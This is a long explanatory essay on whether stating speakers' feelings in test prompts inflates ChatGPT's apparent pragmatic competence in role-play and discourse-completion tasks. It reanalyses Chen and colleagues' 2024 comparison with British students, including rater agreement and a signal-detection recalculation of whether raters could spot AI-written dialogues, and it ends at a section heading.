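# Does telling a language model what attitude to adopt inflate its pragmatic competence in role-play tests?

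## What do role-play tests of pragmatic competence measure, and what is an attitudinal cue?

Pragmatic competence is the ability to use and understand language in a way that fits the speaker's purpose and the social situation. Since the 1980s, linguists have tested it by describing an everyday situation to people, mostly foreign-language learners, and asking what they would say. Researchers now give the same situations to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compare their answers with people's. Some researchers add an attitudinal cue, a line stating how the speakers feel. Whether this cue makes the models look more competent than they are depends first on what the tests measure.

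*A feasibility study for the application of AI-generated conversations in pragmatic analysis* (Chen, Li and Ye, 2024) used the following situation to compare ChatGPT with students at a British university. A friend of a classmate wants to borrow your class notes. You agree to meet her at the library that afternoon but forget. In the evening she calls and says she waited an hour for you.

To respond competently, you first have to recognise the caller's statement of fact as a complaint, even though she hasn't asked for an apology. You also have to judge how serious the lapse is. An hour is much worse than ten minutes, although she was the one who wanted the favour. She is probably annoyed, but she hardly knows you and may be hiding it. Then you have to choose words that suit the situation, such as "I'm so sorry, I completely forgot. Can I bring the notes to you tomorrow?" A reply like "Oh yes,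 the library! How about Thursday?" is just as fluent but inappropriate, because it doesn't acknowledge the lapse or apologise for it.

Apologising is a speech act, something people do by speaking, like requesting, refusing or complaining. As a rough test, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* counts something as a speech act if a person can do it by saying that they are doing it. Apologising passes because saying "I apologise" can be an apology, but convincing fails because saying "I convince you" isn't enough to convince someone.

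Linguists commonly follow Geoffrey Leech in dividing pragmatic competence into two parts. Pragmalinguistic competence is command of the linguistic forms that carry out a speech act, such as "could you" for a request. Sociopragmatic competence is judgement of what the situation calls for, including what people owe each other and how polite or direct to be. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a speaker in an interview uses sociopragmatic competence to sense that the occasion demands formality, then pragmalinguistic competence to avoid slang and organise their answers appropriately.

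A speaker can have one competence without the other. A learner who tells the caller "I have much pity for the forgetting" knows that the caller deserves an apology but lacks the English for it. The person who cheerfully proposes Thursday speaks English well enough to apologize but hasn't noticed that an apology is due. It is often hard to tell which competence a speaker lacked. *Sociopragmatic failure revisited*, an article on conversations between Brazilians and Americans, classes an overly direct question to someone of higher standing as a sociopragmatic failure, but the speaker may have understood the relationship and not known a softer phrase. Thomas, who distinguished the two kinds of failure in 1983, acknowledged that the line between them is fuzzy in some cases.

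### The test formats

The field's main test is the discourse completion task (DCT), in which the participant reads a description of a situation and writes or says what they would say in it. In *Research Methods in Interlanguage Pragmatics*, a review of how researchers study language learners, Šegedin Borovina and Semren reproduce a classic item about a student called Miriam who has forgotten to return a book to her teacher. The teacher expresses hope that Miriam has brought it, and Miriam's reply is left blank. Below the blank, the teacher answers that it is all right but that Miriam should please remember it next week. Few replies other than an apology would fit above that answer, and the reviewers point out that it makes the intended speech act explicit. Tests for humans therefore contained hints long before such tests were given to chatbots.

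In a closed role-play, the researcher describes a situation or delivers a fixed opening remark, and the participant responds in a single turn. An open role-play fixes only the roles and the starting point, and two people then talk for as many turns as they need, without knowing where the conversation will go. The players may be given little information. In *Prompts for speech act realization (role-play)*, one player reads that they are having coffee after work with their manager, with whom they get on well, and that they accidentally spill coffee on his trousers. The other reads the same story from the manager's side. Neither card mentions embarrassment or irritation, so the players supply those themselves.

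The library scenario used a hybrid format in which one participant wrote the whole conversation, about six turns, playing both the waiting caller and the person who forgot her.

None of these formats reproduces what people say in real life. Šegedin Borovina and Semren describe a 1996 study in which Beebe and Cummings compared refusals in a written DCT with those in real telephone calls. The telephone conversations contained four times as many words and more varied ways of refusing, though the content was much the same. *A Tale of four measures of pragmatic knowledge* compared written DCTs, oral DCTs and role-plays with requests that 27 Iranian learners of English made in class over 15 weeks, and none of the three came close to the natural requests. Šegedin Borovina and Semren also report Golato's conclusion that a DCT is better suited to finding out what people think they would say than what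 they actually say. When a researcher compares a person with a language model on such a test, both are producing language for an imagined situation.

### What the scenarios vary

Test writers usually vary three features of the situation, which they take from Brown and Levinson's politeness theory. Power is the speaker's standing relative to the hearer. Social distance is how familiar the two are with each other. Imposition is how much the act demands in goods, effort or obligation. Truman State University's *Power & Solidarity* illustrates increasing imposition with borrowing a pen for a minute, a book for a week, and a car for any length of time. For apologies, the nearest equivalent is the severity of the offence, which is one of the main factors listed in CARLA's *Identifying Important Social Factors*, a teaching page from a language research centre at the University of Minnesota. In the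 library scenario, the two speakers are equals and near-strangers, and one of them lost an hour because of the lapse.

Huang and Lu (2023) used an extensive version of this method in *The difficulty of oral speech act production tasks in second language pragmatics*. They wrote eight situations for each of eight speech acts, one for every combination of social distance (near or distant), power (equal or lower), and imposition (low or high). They dropped four disagreement situations because a native speaker thought it more realistic to keep quiet. Eighty Chinese learners of English then answered the remaining 60 items aloud, with a 20-second limit on most items.

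Apologising was the hardest of the eight acts. Huang and Lu report average scores of about 2.8 out of 5 for apologies, against 3.7 to 4.0 for thanking. Situations with higher imposition also tended to be harder. The ranking may well depend on who takes the test, since apologies scored slightly higher than requests and refusals in an earlier study of Japanese learners that Huang and Lu cite.

A scenario that specifies the three variables of power, distance and imposition normally leaves the participant to infer the speaker's feelings from them.

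### How researchers score the answers

One way to score an answer is to code its strategies, which means sorting its parts into types and counting them. Most coding schemes for apologies go back to the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, which compared requests and apologies in several languages. Scher and Darley (1997), in *How effective are the things people say to apologize*, list the project's five apology strategies: a set phrase such as "I'm sorry", an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, and a promise that it will not happen again. In the model answer to the library call, a coder would mark at least the set phrase and the offer to bring the notes. These categories do not fit every language perfectly. *Apology strategies in Tashelhit* (2024), which drew on 82 students in Morocco who speak this variety of Amazigh, found seven strategies, including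 determinism and self-criticism.

Counting the strategies in an apology doesn't show whether the apology was good. Scher and Darley tested whether strategies improve an apology, using a story much like the library scenario. Their character, Ralph, had promised to phone a friend with information the friend needed for a job interview, but forgot. Thirty-two students read versions of Ralph's apology containing different combinations of four strategies (the experiment left out explanations, which Scher and Darley class as excuses). On nine-point scales, the students rated how appropriate the apology was, how bad Ralph felt and how much they blamed him, among other things. Each strategy independently improved reactions to Ralph, by roughly the same amount.

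Scher and Darley's account of apologies is also directly relevant to attitudinal cues. They argue that an apology mainly has to convey regret. "Pardon me" can count as an apology, but it sounds perfunctory because it doesn't convey the speaker's state of mind.

The other way of scoring is to ask people for ratings. Huang and Lu had two American teachers of English rate the appropriateness of every answer on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues asked students to rate whole conversations, also mostly on five-point scales, but for politeness the choices were less than the rater would expect, a proper level, or more. The proper level is the target, so extra politeness beyond that does not improve the rating.

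*An AI Generated Test of Pragmatic Competence and Connected Speech* (O'Grady, 2023) includes a multiple-choice item much like the library scenario. A student returning books learns that one is late and carries a two-pound fine. The right answer is a casual "sorry about that", and one wrong answer is "Yes, I'm so so sorry, this will never happen again". The speaker must know both that an apology is due and how strong it should be.

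### From a human test to a prompt

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. A prompt is the text that someone gives the model, and the model responds by continuing it one small piece at a time. Developers train chatbots further so that the continuation is a useful reply.

A person taking a role-play test can use more than the text on the role card. They may have an examiner to explain the task, a worked example and another player's face to read, as well as a lifetime of experience with situations such as missed appointments. A model has only its training and the prompt, so the tester must put the situation, the task and the format into text, and the wording can change the kind of answer the model gives. Chen and colleagues had assistants try different templates until ChatGPT consistently produced conversations instead of narratives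 or monologues.

An attitudinal cue is a statement in the test prompt of what a speaker feels. The template Chen and colleagues settled on ends with one for each speaker. In the library scenario, the writer must produce the dialogue "as if you feel apologetic" and make the caller sound annoyed. They note that traditional scenarios for human participants sometimes state an attitude too, as in "You are annoyed by the loud music next door". They moved the attitude into a separate instruction to make it easier for the model to process.

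An attitudinal cue is easy to confuse with other parts of a prompt. A description of the situation supplies facts, such as the hour's wait. A persona prompt instructs a model to speak as a person with a given character, background or style, such as a shy first-year student. A stated goal is an outcome the speaker wants, such as persuading the caller to meet again tomorrow. In principle, all of these leave the speaker's feelings open. The shy student might be mortified or might resent the call, and a speaker can try to arrange a new meeting without feeling remorse.

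In practice, an attitudinal cue can be hard to separate from the other information in a role-play prompt. "She feels annoyed" states an attitude, while "she sounds annoyed" describes a tone of voice from which a participant could infer one. A detailed persona can imply an attitude without naming one. The word "apologetic" comes close to naming the speech act, whereas a participant told that they feel guilty or embarrassed would still have to decide that an apology should follow. An experimenter who changes the persona and the attitude at the same time will have trouble telling which one altered the answer.

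### What a score stands for

The construct of a test is the ability it is meant to measure, in this case pragmatic competence. Validity is the extent to which the scores justify the conclusions people draw about that ability. O'Grady warns that every format affects the scores in its own way, so a score may reflect more than the construct. For example, people overestimate themselves in self-assessments, and raters differ in severity. He recommends combining several kinds of task. Hudson, Detmer and Brown (1995) similarly developed six forms of assessment for requests, apologies and refusals in *Developing prototypic measures of cross-cultural pragmatics*.

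An attitudinal cue poses a more specific problem because it may supply part of the answer. In a testing framework from the NFLRC, a foreign-language resource centre at the University of Hawaii, the first scoring criterion is recognition of the speech act, followed by wording, directness and politeness. Someone who has just read "as if you feel apologetic" has much less to recognise, but they still have to find the words and judge how much apology an hour at the library calls for.

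If the cue helps people and models equally, it raises both sets of scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. But if nearly everyone would have apologised to the caller anyway, while the model would sometimes have offered her Thursday instead, the cue would raise the model's score and barely change the human one. Some of the resemblance between them would then come from the prompt. Inflation is the amount the cue adds to the model's score beyond what it adds to human scores. The question is whether the cue produces any inflation, and how much.

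## What did the study that reported parity do and find?

Chen and colleagues published their comparison in the *Journal of Pragmatics* in February 2024. They wanted to know whether AI-generated conversations could serve as research data, as conversations written by people already do. They had ChatGPT and a group of students write dialogues for the same situations, compared the language, and asked students to rate the dialogues without telling them who had written which.

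Chen and colleagues mainly reported parity, a finding that models and humans do not differ on a measure. In their abstract, they write that ChatGPT performed as well as the students on four of five pragmalinguistic features and five of six sociopragmatic ones, and that the students could not distinguish its conversations from human ones. The evidence for parity on these features is weaker than the counts suggest, and the last claim is wrong according to the study's own numbers.

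The paper does not specify which version of ChatGPT was used. When the data were collected, ChatGPT offered only written text and was far weaker than the chatbots of late 2026, so the results apply to an early model.

### The scenarios and the prompt

Chen and colleagues collected 212 different scenarios from 36 papers, published between 1984 and 2022, on how English speakers perform speech acts. They kept 74 that were close to students' lives, many of them set on campus. Twenty call for a request, 13 for a refusal, nine for a complaint and eight for an apology. The remaining 24 cover suggestions, advice, compliments and a few rarer acts. The speaker has the same power as the hearer in 41 scenarios, less in 21 and more in 12. The two are close in 20 scenarios, acquaintances in 33 and distant in 21.

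The study reused published scenarios, which had the advantage that each had already worked with human participants. However, ChatGPT's training text may have included some of them, along with discussions of typical answers.

Five student assistants rewrote the scenarios. They addressed the writer as "you" because ChatGPT might otherwise produce a scene between two other people. They also removed most clues to gender so that students could imagine whomever they liked.

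The finished template begins with an instruction to write a dialogue of no more than six sentences, followed by the scenario and then the attitudinal cue ("as if you feel apologetic"). The length limit was necessary because ChatGPT otherwise continued the conversation until it drifted away from the scenario. The template uses "sentences" because ChatGPT took a sentence to mean everything one speaker says before the other replies. The students' version used "turns" instead. According to the methods section, the students otherwise received the same formatted scenarios, although whether they saw the cue was later disputed.

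The feelings had to suit the situation. Chen and colleagues reason that someone who has missed an appointment would typically feel apologetic. A person made this sociopragmatic judgement before ChatGPT received the prompt.

### The writers and the raters

Forty-two students at a British university volunteered. Thirty-three were women, 36 were in their twenties, and 38 had English as their first language. Each was meant to write two conversations, for randomly assigned scenarios. Thirty-seven did so, and two of them wrote a few more. The students wrote 82 conversations in total. The assistants had ChatGPT write two conversations for every scenario, 148 in all, and opened a new chat each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. The human data therefore include only about one conversation per scenario, and one student's habits can strongly influence them.

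Each student wrote both sides of the dialogue, as ChatGPT did, so this was not live role-play, and no student had to respond to a reply they hadn't planned. In a live version of the library scenario, the caller might fall silent or say coldly that the notes no longer matter, and the other player would have to react on the spot. The writer also learns from the template that the caller is annoyed, which a live player would have to work out from her words and tone.

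The raters came from the same group of volunteers. Thirty-eight of them each received about nine conversations, which covered three scenarios, each with one human-written dialogue and two by ChatGPT in random order. Nobody rated their own work. The raters knew that some conversations might be AI-generated but not how many. They scored each conversation on six sociopragmatic features and guessed whether a human or an AI had written it. At least two students rated 147 of the conversations, one student rated each of another 60, and nobody rated the remaining 15, which came from five scenarios and included both human and generated conversations.

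Chen and colleagues checked whether the raters agreed by testing for differences between people who had rated the same scenarios. They got a p value of 0.9891 and took it as a sign of acceptable agreement. A p value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were really none, and researchers usually call a result significant when it falls below 0.05. A high value means that the test found no evidence of disagreement, but it does not measure how often two raters gave the same score.

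### Vocabulary, sentences and strategies

The study compared five pragmalinguistic features but tested only two for significance, the variety of words and the variety of sentence structures.

The test found no significant difference in vocabulary (p = 0.4191) but a very large one in sentence structure (p rounds to 0.0000). To measure structure, Chen and colleagues had software draw a tree for each sentence showing which words depend on which, then divided the number of different trees by the total. ChatGPT used a wider range of structures and did so consistently, while the students varied a good deal among themselves. Chen and colleagues describe this as ChatGPT outperforming people, which is debatable because someone apologising on the phone for a forgotten meeting has no particular reason to vary their syntax.

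A comparison with recorded speech gave a different result for vocabulary. In *AI, be less ‘stereotypical’*, Tantucci and Sparvoli took real telephone calls between Chinese family members and had ChatGPT produce its own versions from the speakers' demographics and the context. ChatGPT's vocabulary was much less diverse than the families'. Its directives, the speech acts that try to get someone to do something, were mostly recommendations, whereas the families' were more varied. This does not overturn the British study's result, because the language and the task both differ, but it suggests that six-turn dialogues written by students may be easier to match than real family phone calls.

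For the other three features, Chen and colleagues compared proportions and judged whether they looked alike.

One of these was discourse relations, the links between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast. ChatGPT and the students used the same seven of 30 possible types, and the authors call the broad patterns very similar, but the proportions are less alike than that suggests. Contrast and simple conjunction made up 70% of ChatGPT's links and 52% of the students'. Links of cause made up under 5% of ChatGPT's and 12% of the students', and links of time made up 7% and 17%. The students' characters seem to have spent more of their turns explaining what happened and when.

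The case for parity is strongest for requests. "Please" and "can you" or "could you" topped the list of characteristic expressions for both ChatGPT and the students. The first author and an assistant also coded the strategies by hand. The most common one, a question about the hearer's ability or willingness ("could you..."), differed by only 0.75 percentage points between the groups. Giving a reason differed by about three points and thanking by less than half a point. ChatGPT used more sweeteners, such as "that is very kind of you", and the students used more confirmations, such as "yeah". Much of the gap in confirmations came from one student's dialogue about missing a class for a brother's wedding, in which four turns began with "yes" or "yeah". Without that dialogue, the gap shrank to about 1.3 points.

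Refusals differed more. Both groups most often gave a reason (30% of strategies in one group and 27.6% in the other), but ChatGPT expressed about five percentage points more inability or unwillingness, empathy and gratitude, and the students about four points more regret. The wording differed more clearly. For every 100 refusal conversations, ChatGPT used "I understand" 100 times and "I appreciate" 65 times, and neither phrase was on the students' list of frequent expressions. The students used "sorry" 108 times per 100 conversations, against 42 for ChatGPT, which also used "I apologize" 27 times. For example, one student's character would have liked to stay and help "but I have an appointment", while one of ChatGPT's characters began, "I understand the importance of the task".

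These figures come from a small sample. Thirteen refusal scenarios yielded 26 generated conversations and only about a dozen human ones, and four of ChatGPT's conversations contained 10 of its 17 expressions of gratitude. So Chen and colleagues leave open whether ChatGPT tends to be overly understanding and grateful. They also suggest that the students' extra regret may reflect the large share of women among them, since some earlier research found that women feel more apologetic than men. But the same line of research would also predict more gratitude from the students, and ChatGPT expressed more.

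Models also refuse differently when they are not playing a character. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models refuse their own users. Ninety percent of those refusals were explicit, only 3% opened with an explanation to soften the refusal, and none contained a hedge. The models and the coding scheme were different, so the percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones. Still, chatbots do not normally refuse as courteously as they did in the role-play, so something in the task drew out the courtesy. The attitudinal cue is one possible cause, as are the scenario and the request for a dialogue.

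Chen and colleagues coded strategies only for requests and refusals, which had the most scenarios and well-established coding schemes. They therefore did not count how often ChatGPT and the students admitted responsibility or offered a repair in the eight apology scenarios, where a cue such as "apologetic" comes closest to naming the speech act.

### The six ratings

The sociopragmatic comparison relied on the students' ratings. Chen and colleagues ran three tests on each feature. One was a paired test, which compares the scores the same rater gave to generated and human-written conversations and so partly corrects for some raters being harsher than others. The other two pool all the scores for each kind of conversation without matching them by rater.

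| Feature | Pooled test (permutation) | Pooled test (Mann-Whitney) | Paired test (Wilcoxon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.0009 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Politeness | 0.2316 | 0.8278 | 0.0379 |
| Indirectness | 0.2918 | 0.3083 | 0.0919 |
| Adherence to social norms | 0.3804 | 0.1984 | 0.1648 |
| Appropriateness of strategies | 0.4529 | 0.7408 | 0.3095 |
| Understanding of context | 0.5350 | 0.6494 | 0.5000 |

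Formality is the only clear difference, and it favours ChatGPT. Raters gave the top score, for a proper level of formality, more often to ChatGPT's conversations, and the middle score, for an acceptable level, more often to the human ones. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the students' age, because they grew up writing text messages.

The politeness result is better described as uncertain than as parity. The paired test gave a p-value of 0.0379, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, yet the authors count politeness among the five features with no difference. They name no threshold and mark only the formality results as significant. There is a reasonable case for their decision, because the table contains 18 tests, and about one in 20 would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the two kinds of conversation were equally good. A strict correction for testing six features would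 lower the threshold to about 0.008. Formality would still be significant by a wide margin, but politeness would not. However, the authors mention no such correction, and the low value comes from the test that takes the raters' severity into account.

On the politeness scale, a proper level scored three points, too much politeness two and too little one. A lower average could therefore mean that a group was too polite, too rude or a mixture of the two, and the authors do not report which group did better.

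None of the tests found a significant difference on the remaining four features, though that alone does not establish that the two groups were equal. Raters found ChatGPT's refusals appropriate even though it thanked more and apologised less than the students did, and people can refuse acceptably in more than one way. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) reported a similar split when people and newer models responded to the same social scenarios. Human evaluators preferred the models' responses, but the models' choice of politeness strategies differed systematically from people's. Good ratings are therefore weak evidence that a model speaks as people do.

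### Could the raters tell which was which?

At the end of each questionnaire, the rater had to decide whether the conversation was the work of a human or an AI. Chen and colleagues list the decisions separately for the two ChatGPT conversations in each scenario. Added together, they look like this:

| | Rater answered "human" | Rater answered "AI" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 93 (81%) | 22 (19%) | 115 |
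| Generated by ChatGPT | 125 (50%) | 127 (50%) | 252 |

The authors write that the raters wrongly categorised over half of the conversations. In fact 147 of the 367 decisions were wrong, which is 40%. (The total is itself a small puzzle, since the paper elsewhere gives the number of evaluations as 354.)

The more serious problem is the statistical argument. Chen and colleagues compared the raters' answers for each kind of conversation with chance. The raters did much better than chance on the human-written conversations but no better on ChatGPT's (p > 0.2). Chen and colleagues concluded from this that people could not identify the generated conversations.

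The 50% score on ChatGPT's conversations does not show that the raters were guessing, because they leaned towards answering "human". They gave that answer in 59% of all decisions, although people had written only 31% of the conversations. If none of the raters could tell the two kinds apart, they should have answered "human" about 59% of the time for both. They actually gave that answer for 81% of the human-written conversations and 50% of the generated ones.

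Overall accuracy would not settle the matter either. The raters were right 60% of the time, but someone who always answered "AI" would have been right 69% of the time, because two of every three conversations came from ChatGPT.

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard tool for this problem. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that a percentage of correct answers mixes sensitivity, which is how well someone distinguishes two kinds of item, with response bias, which is how much they favour one answer. To separate the two, the theory assumes that each conversation gives the rater a stronger or weaker impression of humanness. The impressions from human-written conversations form one bell curve and those from generated conversations form another. The rater answers "human" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold. Lowering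 the threshold produces more "human" answers for both kinds of conversation without moving the curves.

The sensitivity index, d′ (pronounced "d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Zero means that the rater cannot distinguish them at all. The formula is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, here the share of human-written conversations that raters called human, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of generated conversations that they also called human. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, the point with that proportion of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of its centre, so z(0.5) is 0.

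For these raters, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The hit rate is 93 ÷ 115 = 0.809.
2. The false-alarm rate is 125 ÷ 252 = 0.496.
3. On the bell curve, z(0.809) is about 0.87 and z(0.496) is about −0.01.
4. So d′ = 0.87 − (−0.01) = 0.88.

It makes no difference which kind of conversation counts as the signal. Starting from the correct "AI" answers instead gives the same 0.88.

Stanislaw and Todorov also give a measure of bias, c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. Here c is about −0.43. A negative value means the raters leaned towards answering "human", and zero would mean no leaning. Their formula for converting d′ estimates how often these raters should pick correctly if shown one human-written and one generated conversation and asked which was the human one. It divides d′ by the square root of two and finds the share of the bell curve to the left of the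 result, which gives about 73%, against 50% for guessing.

This is a moderate ability. For comparison, in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024), fingerprint examiners and untrained people judged whether difficult pairs of prints came from the same finger. The untrained group was right about 70% of the matching pairs but only 48% of the non-matching ones, a pattern much like that of the students reading ChatGPT's dialogues. Robson and colleagues describe the untrained group's performance as better than chance. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.48 for the untrained group and 1.9 for the examiners, so the students fall in between, somewhat closer to the untrained group.

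The figure of 0.88 should be treated with some caution. The 367 decisions are not independent, because each student made about nine of them and many conversations had more than one rater. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for d′ would run from about 0.6 to 1.2. The real interval is wider, though it would have to be nearly three times as wide to include zero. The students also saw three conversations per scenario side by side, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the students some advantage, even though they were instructed not to compare the conversations. Finally, the figure pools the answers of 38 people, which Stanislaw and Todorov recommend only when people have similar sensitivity and bias. A few students who were especially good at the task could account for much of the result.

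Even with these reservations, the data suggest that raters could often tell the difference but were reluctant to answer "AI". It is unclear how they recognised ChatGPT, though its greater formality, which the same raters noticed, is a plausible explanation. The result also limits how much the cue can have achieved, since ChatGPT's conversations remained recognisable to some degree despite it.

### No uncued condition

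All 148 generated conversations came from prompts with an attitudinal cue. The study did not test ChatGPT on the same scenarios without the cue in the last line.

To calculate inflation, you need four scores: the model's and people's, each with and without the cue. The study provides only one score for ChatGPT and one for the students, so it cannot show how much, if any, of ChatGPT's performance came from the cue.

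Some evidence hints that the prompt mattered. Chen and colleagues found the cue effective in getting natural conversations out of ChatGPT, but they report no figures for the templates that their assistants tried and rejected. Those trials were partly meant to get dialogues instead of stories, so "natural" need not mean more appropriate. In a conference abstract from JALT, an association of language teachers in Japan, Bradford Lee reported that ChatGPT 3.5's answers in role-plays and discourse completion tasks were generally suitable but "highly dependent on the amount of context provided". That context could include the speakers' relationship and the hour's wait as well as a cue, and the abstract does not separate their effects.

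The cue could also have made ChatGPT look less human. A model given the word "apologetic" may apologise too much, which raters would mark as more polite than they expected and perhaps recognise as machine-written. The extra gratitude in the refusals might be ChatGPT's default or a response to the feelings the assistants wrote into those prompts. Removing the cue could therefore lower some of ChatGPT's scores and raise others.

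Chen and colleagues recommended generated conversations as data for research and as a baseline for language learners, but with several caveats. Their study covered only written conversations in English, and they warned that ChatGPT did less well in other languages. They also wrote that other types of prompts might require a new evaluation of how closely the results resemble human conversation. The same 74 scenarios without their final line would be one such type.

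## Did the human participants receive the same cue?

Chen and colleagues never tested ChatGPT without the attitudinal cue. Their comparison would have a more obvious flaw if only ChatGPT had received the cue. Godwin-Jones (2024) wrote in *Generative AI, Pragmatics, and Authenticity in Second Language Learning* that ChatGPT's results depended on "attitudinal indicators" that were "not included in the scenarios used by the human subjects". He quoted the cue from the library scenario and concluded that the researchers had instructed the AI how to "feel" so that it could produce appropriate language.

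He was probably wrong about the students, judging by the study's description of its method. ChatGPT may have had other advantages, though, which are easy to confuse with the one he alleged.

### What Godwin-Jones concluded

Godwin-Jones argues that a model can learn the set phrases for apologising from its training text (pragmalinguistic competence), but struggles to respond to another person's state of mind (sociopragmatic competence) because it has no experience of social life. ChatGPT matched the students on sociopragmatic features, which counts against his argument. But the result would not count against it if the researchers had told ChatGPT what both speakers felt and left the students to work it out.

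He concluded that chatbots need help to respond appropriately, which limits their value as partners for free conversation. To support this, he cited a test in which ChatGPT needed extra hints to find the implied meaning of short dialogues. He thought that more training might produce a better practice partner, but that not every learner would have access to it. He still recommended ordinary chatbots to beginners, who can use them to practise pronunciation and gain confidence when they have nobody to talk to.

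This conclusion goes further than the evidence, even if he was right about the students. The study had no uncued condition, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT needed the help it received. Chen and colleagues suggest that the cue worked because ChatGPT is good at identifying emotions, as earlier research had found. A model with that ability might have recognised the caller's annoyance from the hour's wait alone. ChatGPT also wrote both speakers' lines, so the study involved no free conversation.

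His point is stronger for unplanned conversations. A teacher can't write the cue in advance if the caller's feelings depend on what the learner says. A clumsy apology might make her angrier, and a line at the top of the chat describing her as annoyed doesn't cover that.

In a planned exercise, however, a teacher may want the cue. In *Profiling learners' affective engagement*, Godwin-Jones (2026) describes chatbots as endlessly patient and non-judgmental. If a learner practises the library call with such a chatbot, the caller may forgive them at once unless someone has told the chatbot to be annoyed. In this later article he still doubts that chatbots can teach pragmatics, but for reasons that don't depend on the cue. He argues that their style stays much the same whatever the other person says, that they tend to apologise too much, and that they can only simulate emotional engagement.

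### What the students received

Chen and colleagues write that their assistants put all 74 scenarios into the finished template, which ends with the cue. They then gave these "formatted scenarios" to ChatGPT and the students, and the only change they report is replacing "sentences" with "turns".

The students probably received the cue too. "Formatted scenarios" could conceivably mean just the descriptions of the situations, without the instructions before and after them, but the word "sentences" appears in the opening instruction, so the students' version must have included at least that part of the template. The authors call their change slight, and leaving out the whole last line would have been a much bigger change than swapping one word. The paper's library example also supports this reading, because a note in brackets gives the students' wording of the opening instruction and there is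 no such note beside the cue.

A reader could understandably get the opposite impression. When the authors explain the cue, they discuss only its effect on ChatGPT, then mention that "traditional" scenarios sometimes state an attitude too. These are older scenarios from published research, but a reader could mistake them for the ones the students used. Godwin-Jones may even have meant the participants in that older research by "the human subjects", although his wording more naturally refers to the students.

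The students' question sheets would show whether they received the same cue. The 74 scenarios are in Appendix B of Chen and colleagues' article, but the accepted manuscript in the University of Central Lancashire's repository ends at the reference list, and the repository's record lists no separate file for the appendices. The manuscript prints only the library scenario in full.

The authors may also have described their procedure differently in an earlier preprint, posted on the research-sharing site SSRN. Godwin-Jones's reference list combines the journal's volume and page numbers with the preprint's identifier. But he cites page 17 for the cue, which fits the journal version. The article runs from page 14 to page 30, and the cue appears about a quarter of the way through the manuscript. So he probably read much the same description of the method.

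The available text strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the students received the cue. The authors never explicitly say that the students saw the last line.

### How later papers describe the study

Two later accounts of the study leave the charge out. One, a 2025 conference abstract by Godwin-Jones in *Generative AI and L2 pragmatics*, cites Chen and colleagues as evidence that AI is much less effective at sociopragmatics than at learning set phrases, but they had reported parity on most sociopragmatic features. The cue might be a reason to discount that parity, but the abstract doesn't mention the cue.

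In both the abstract and the 2024 article, he also cites the study for the claim that ChatGPT is often overly polite and formal, but the raters preferred ChatGPT's level of formality. These slips are another reason to prefer the authors' description of their method over his.

Tantucci and Sparvoli, by contrast, omit the cue when they summarise the parity result in their review of earlier research, so someone who read only their summary would not learn that every prompt stated how the speakers felt.

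### Was the comparison with the students equal?

The dispute over the cue mixes up four comparisons. One compares ChatGPT's conversations with those of the study's own students, and another compares them with earlier findings about how people speak. A third compares the rewritten scenarios with the originals. The fourth compares a template that researchers adjusted to suit ChatGPT with one adjusted to suit people. The cue may be fair in one of these comparisons and unfair in another.

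ChatGPT and the students seem to have received the same cue. The length limit differed slightly, because Chen and colleagues allowed the students to write more or fewer than six turns. Most conversations stayed close to six, but the one about missing a class for a brother's wedding ran to 12.

Even so, equal treatment doesn't rule out inflation, because the same line could have helped ChatGPT more than it helped the students.

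### Were the original scenarios different?

The authors defend the cue by arguing that it was not uncommon for older scenarios to specify an attitude, such as annoyance at loud music next door. This reasonably answers anyone who thinks researchers invented such cues to help chatbots.

It does not show that the rewritten scenarios were equivalent to the originals. All 74 rewritten scenarios state one or two attitudes. "Not uncommon" implies that some of the originals stated none, so the assistants must have added attitudes to at least some of them. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of their 212 source scenarios, or of the 74 they chose, state an attitude. The role cards about coffee spilled on a manager's trousers, which come from a different source, show that a scenario can work without a stated attitude.

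The music example also differs from the library cue. It seems to come from a complaint scenario, where a participant who didn't mind the music would have nothing to complain about, whereas someone who has left another person waiting for an hour already has a reason to apologise.

The music example also states only the speaker's own feelings, whereas the library cue gives the caller's as well. Working out how upset the other person is is a large part of the sociopragmatic judgement an apology requires. In the music example, "you are annoyed" is a fact in the story, so the participant can hide the annoyance and ask politely for less noise. The library cue is an instruction about how to write the conversation, so the feelings are supposed to show.

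The defence therefore works best for the nine complaint scenarios and worst for the eight apologies. The feelings that the assistants added also weaken one of the authors' reasons for using published scenarios, which was that these had already proved effective with English speakers. That evidence applies to the original wording, and adding a feeling makes a slightly different test.

### Do the results match earlier findings about people?

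Chen and colleagues support their results by noting that ChatGPT and the students favoured the same strategies as people in earlier research. In requests, both often asked about the hearer's ability or willingness and gave a reason, as British speakers did in Saeko Fukushima's 1996 study. In refusals, both often gave reasons and expressed regret and gratitude, as earlier researchers had found among Australian and American speakers of English.

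ChatGPT received a cue every time, but at least some of the earlier human participants probably received none. One of the cited studies included requests that people made in everyday life, without any test prompt.

The cue probably explains little of the agreement on requests, because English speakers say "could you" and give a reason in many moods. It may explain more of the agreement on refusals. Regret and gratitude are themselves attitudes, and a prompt that tells a writer to sound regretful is likely to produce more apologies.

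The students' responses provide a partial check on the cue's effect. If the students had the cue and still favoured the same strategies as earlier participants who had none, the cue can't have changed people's main choices much. But the authors compare only which strategies were common, not how common they were. The cue could have doubled the number of apologies in the refusals without changing which strategies were common.

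### A template fitted to ChatGPT

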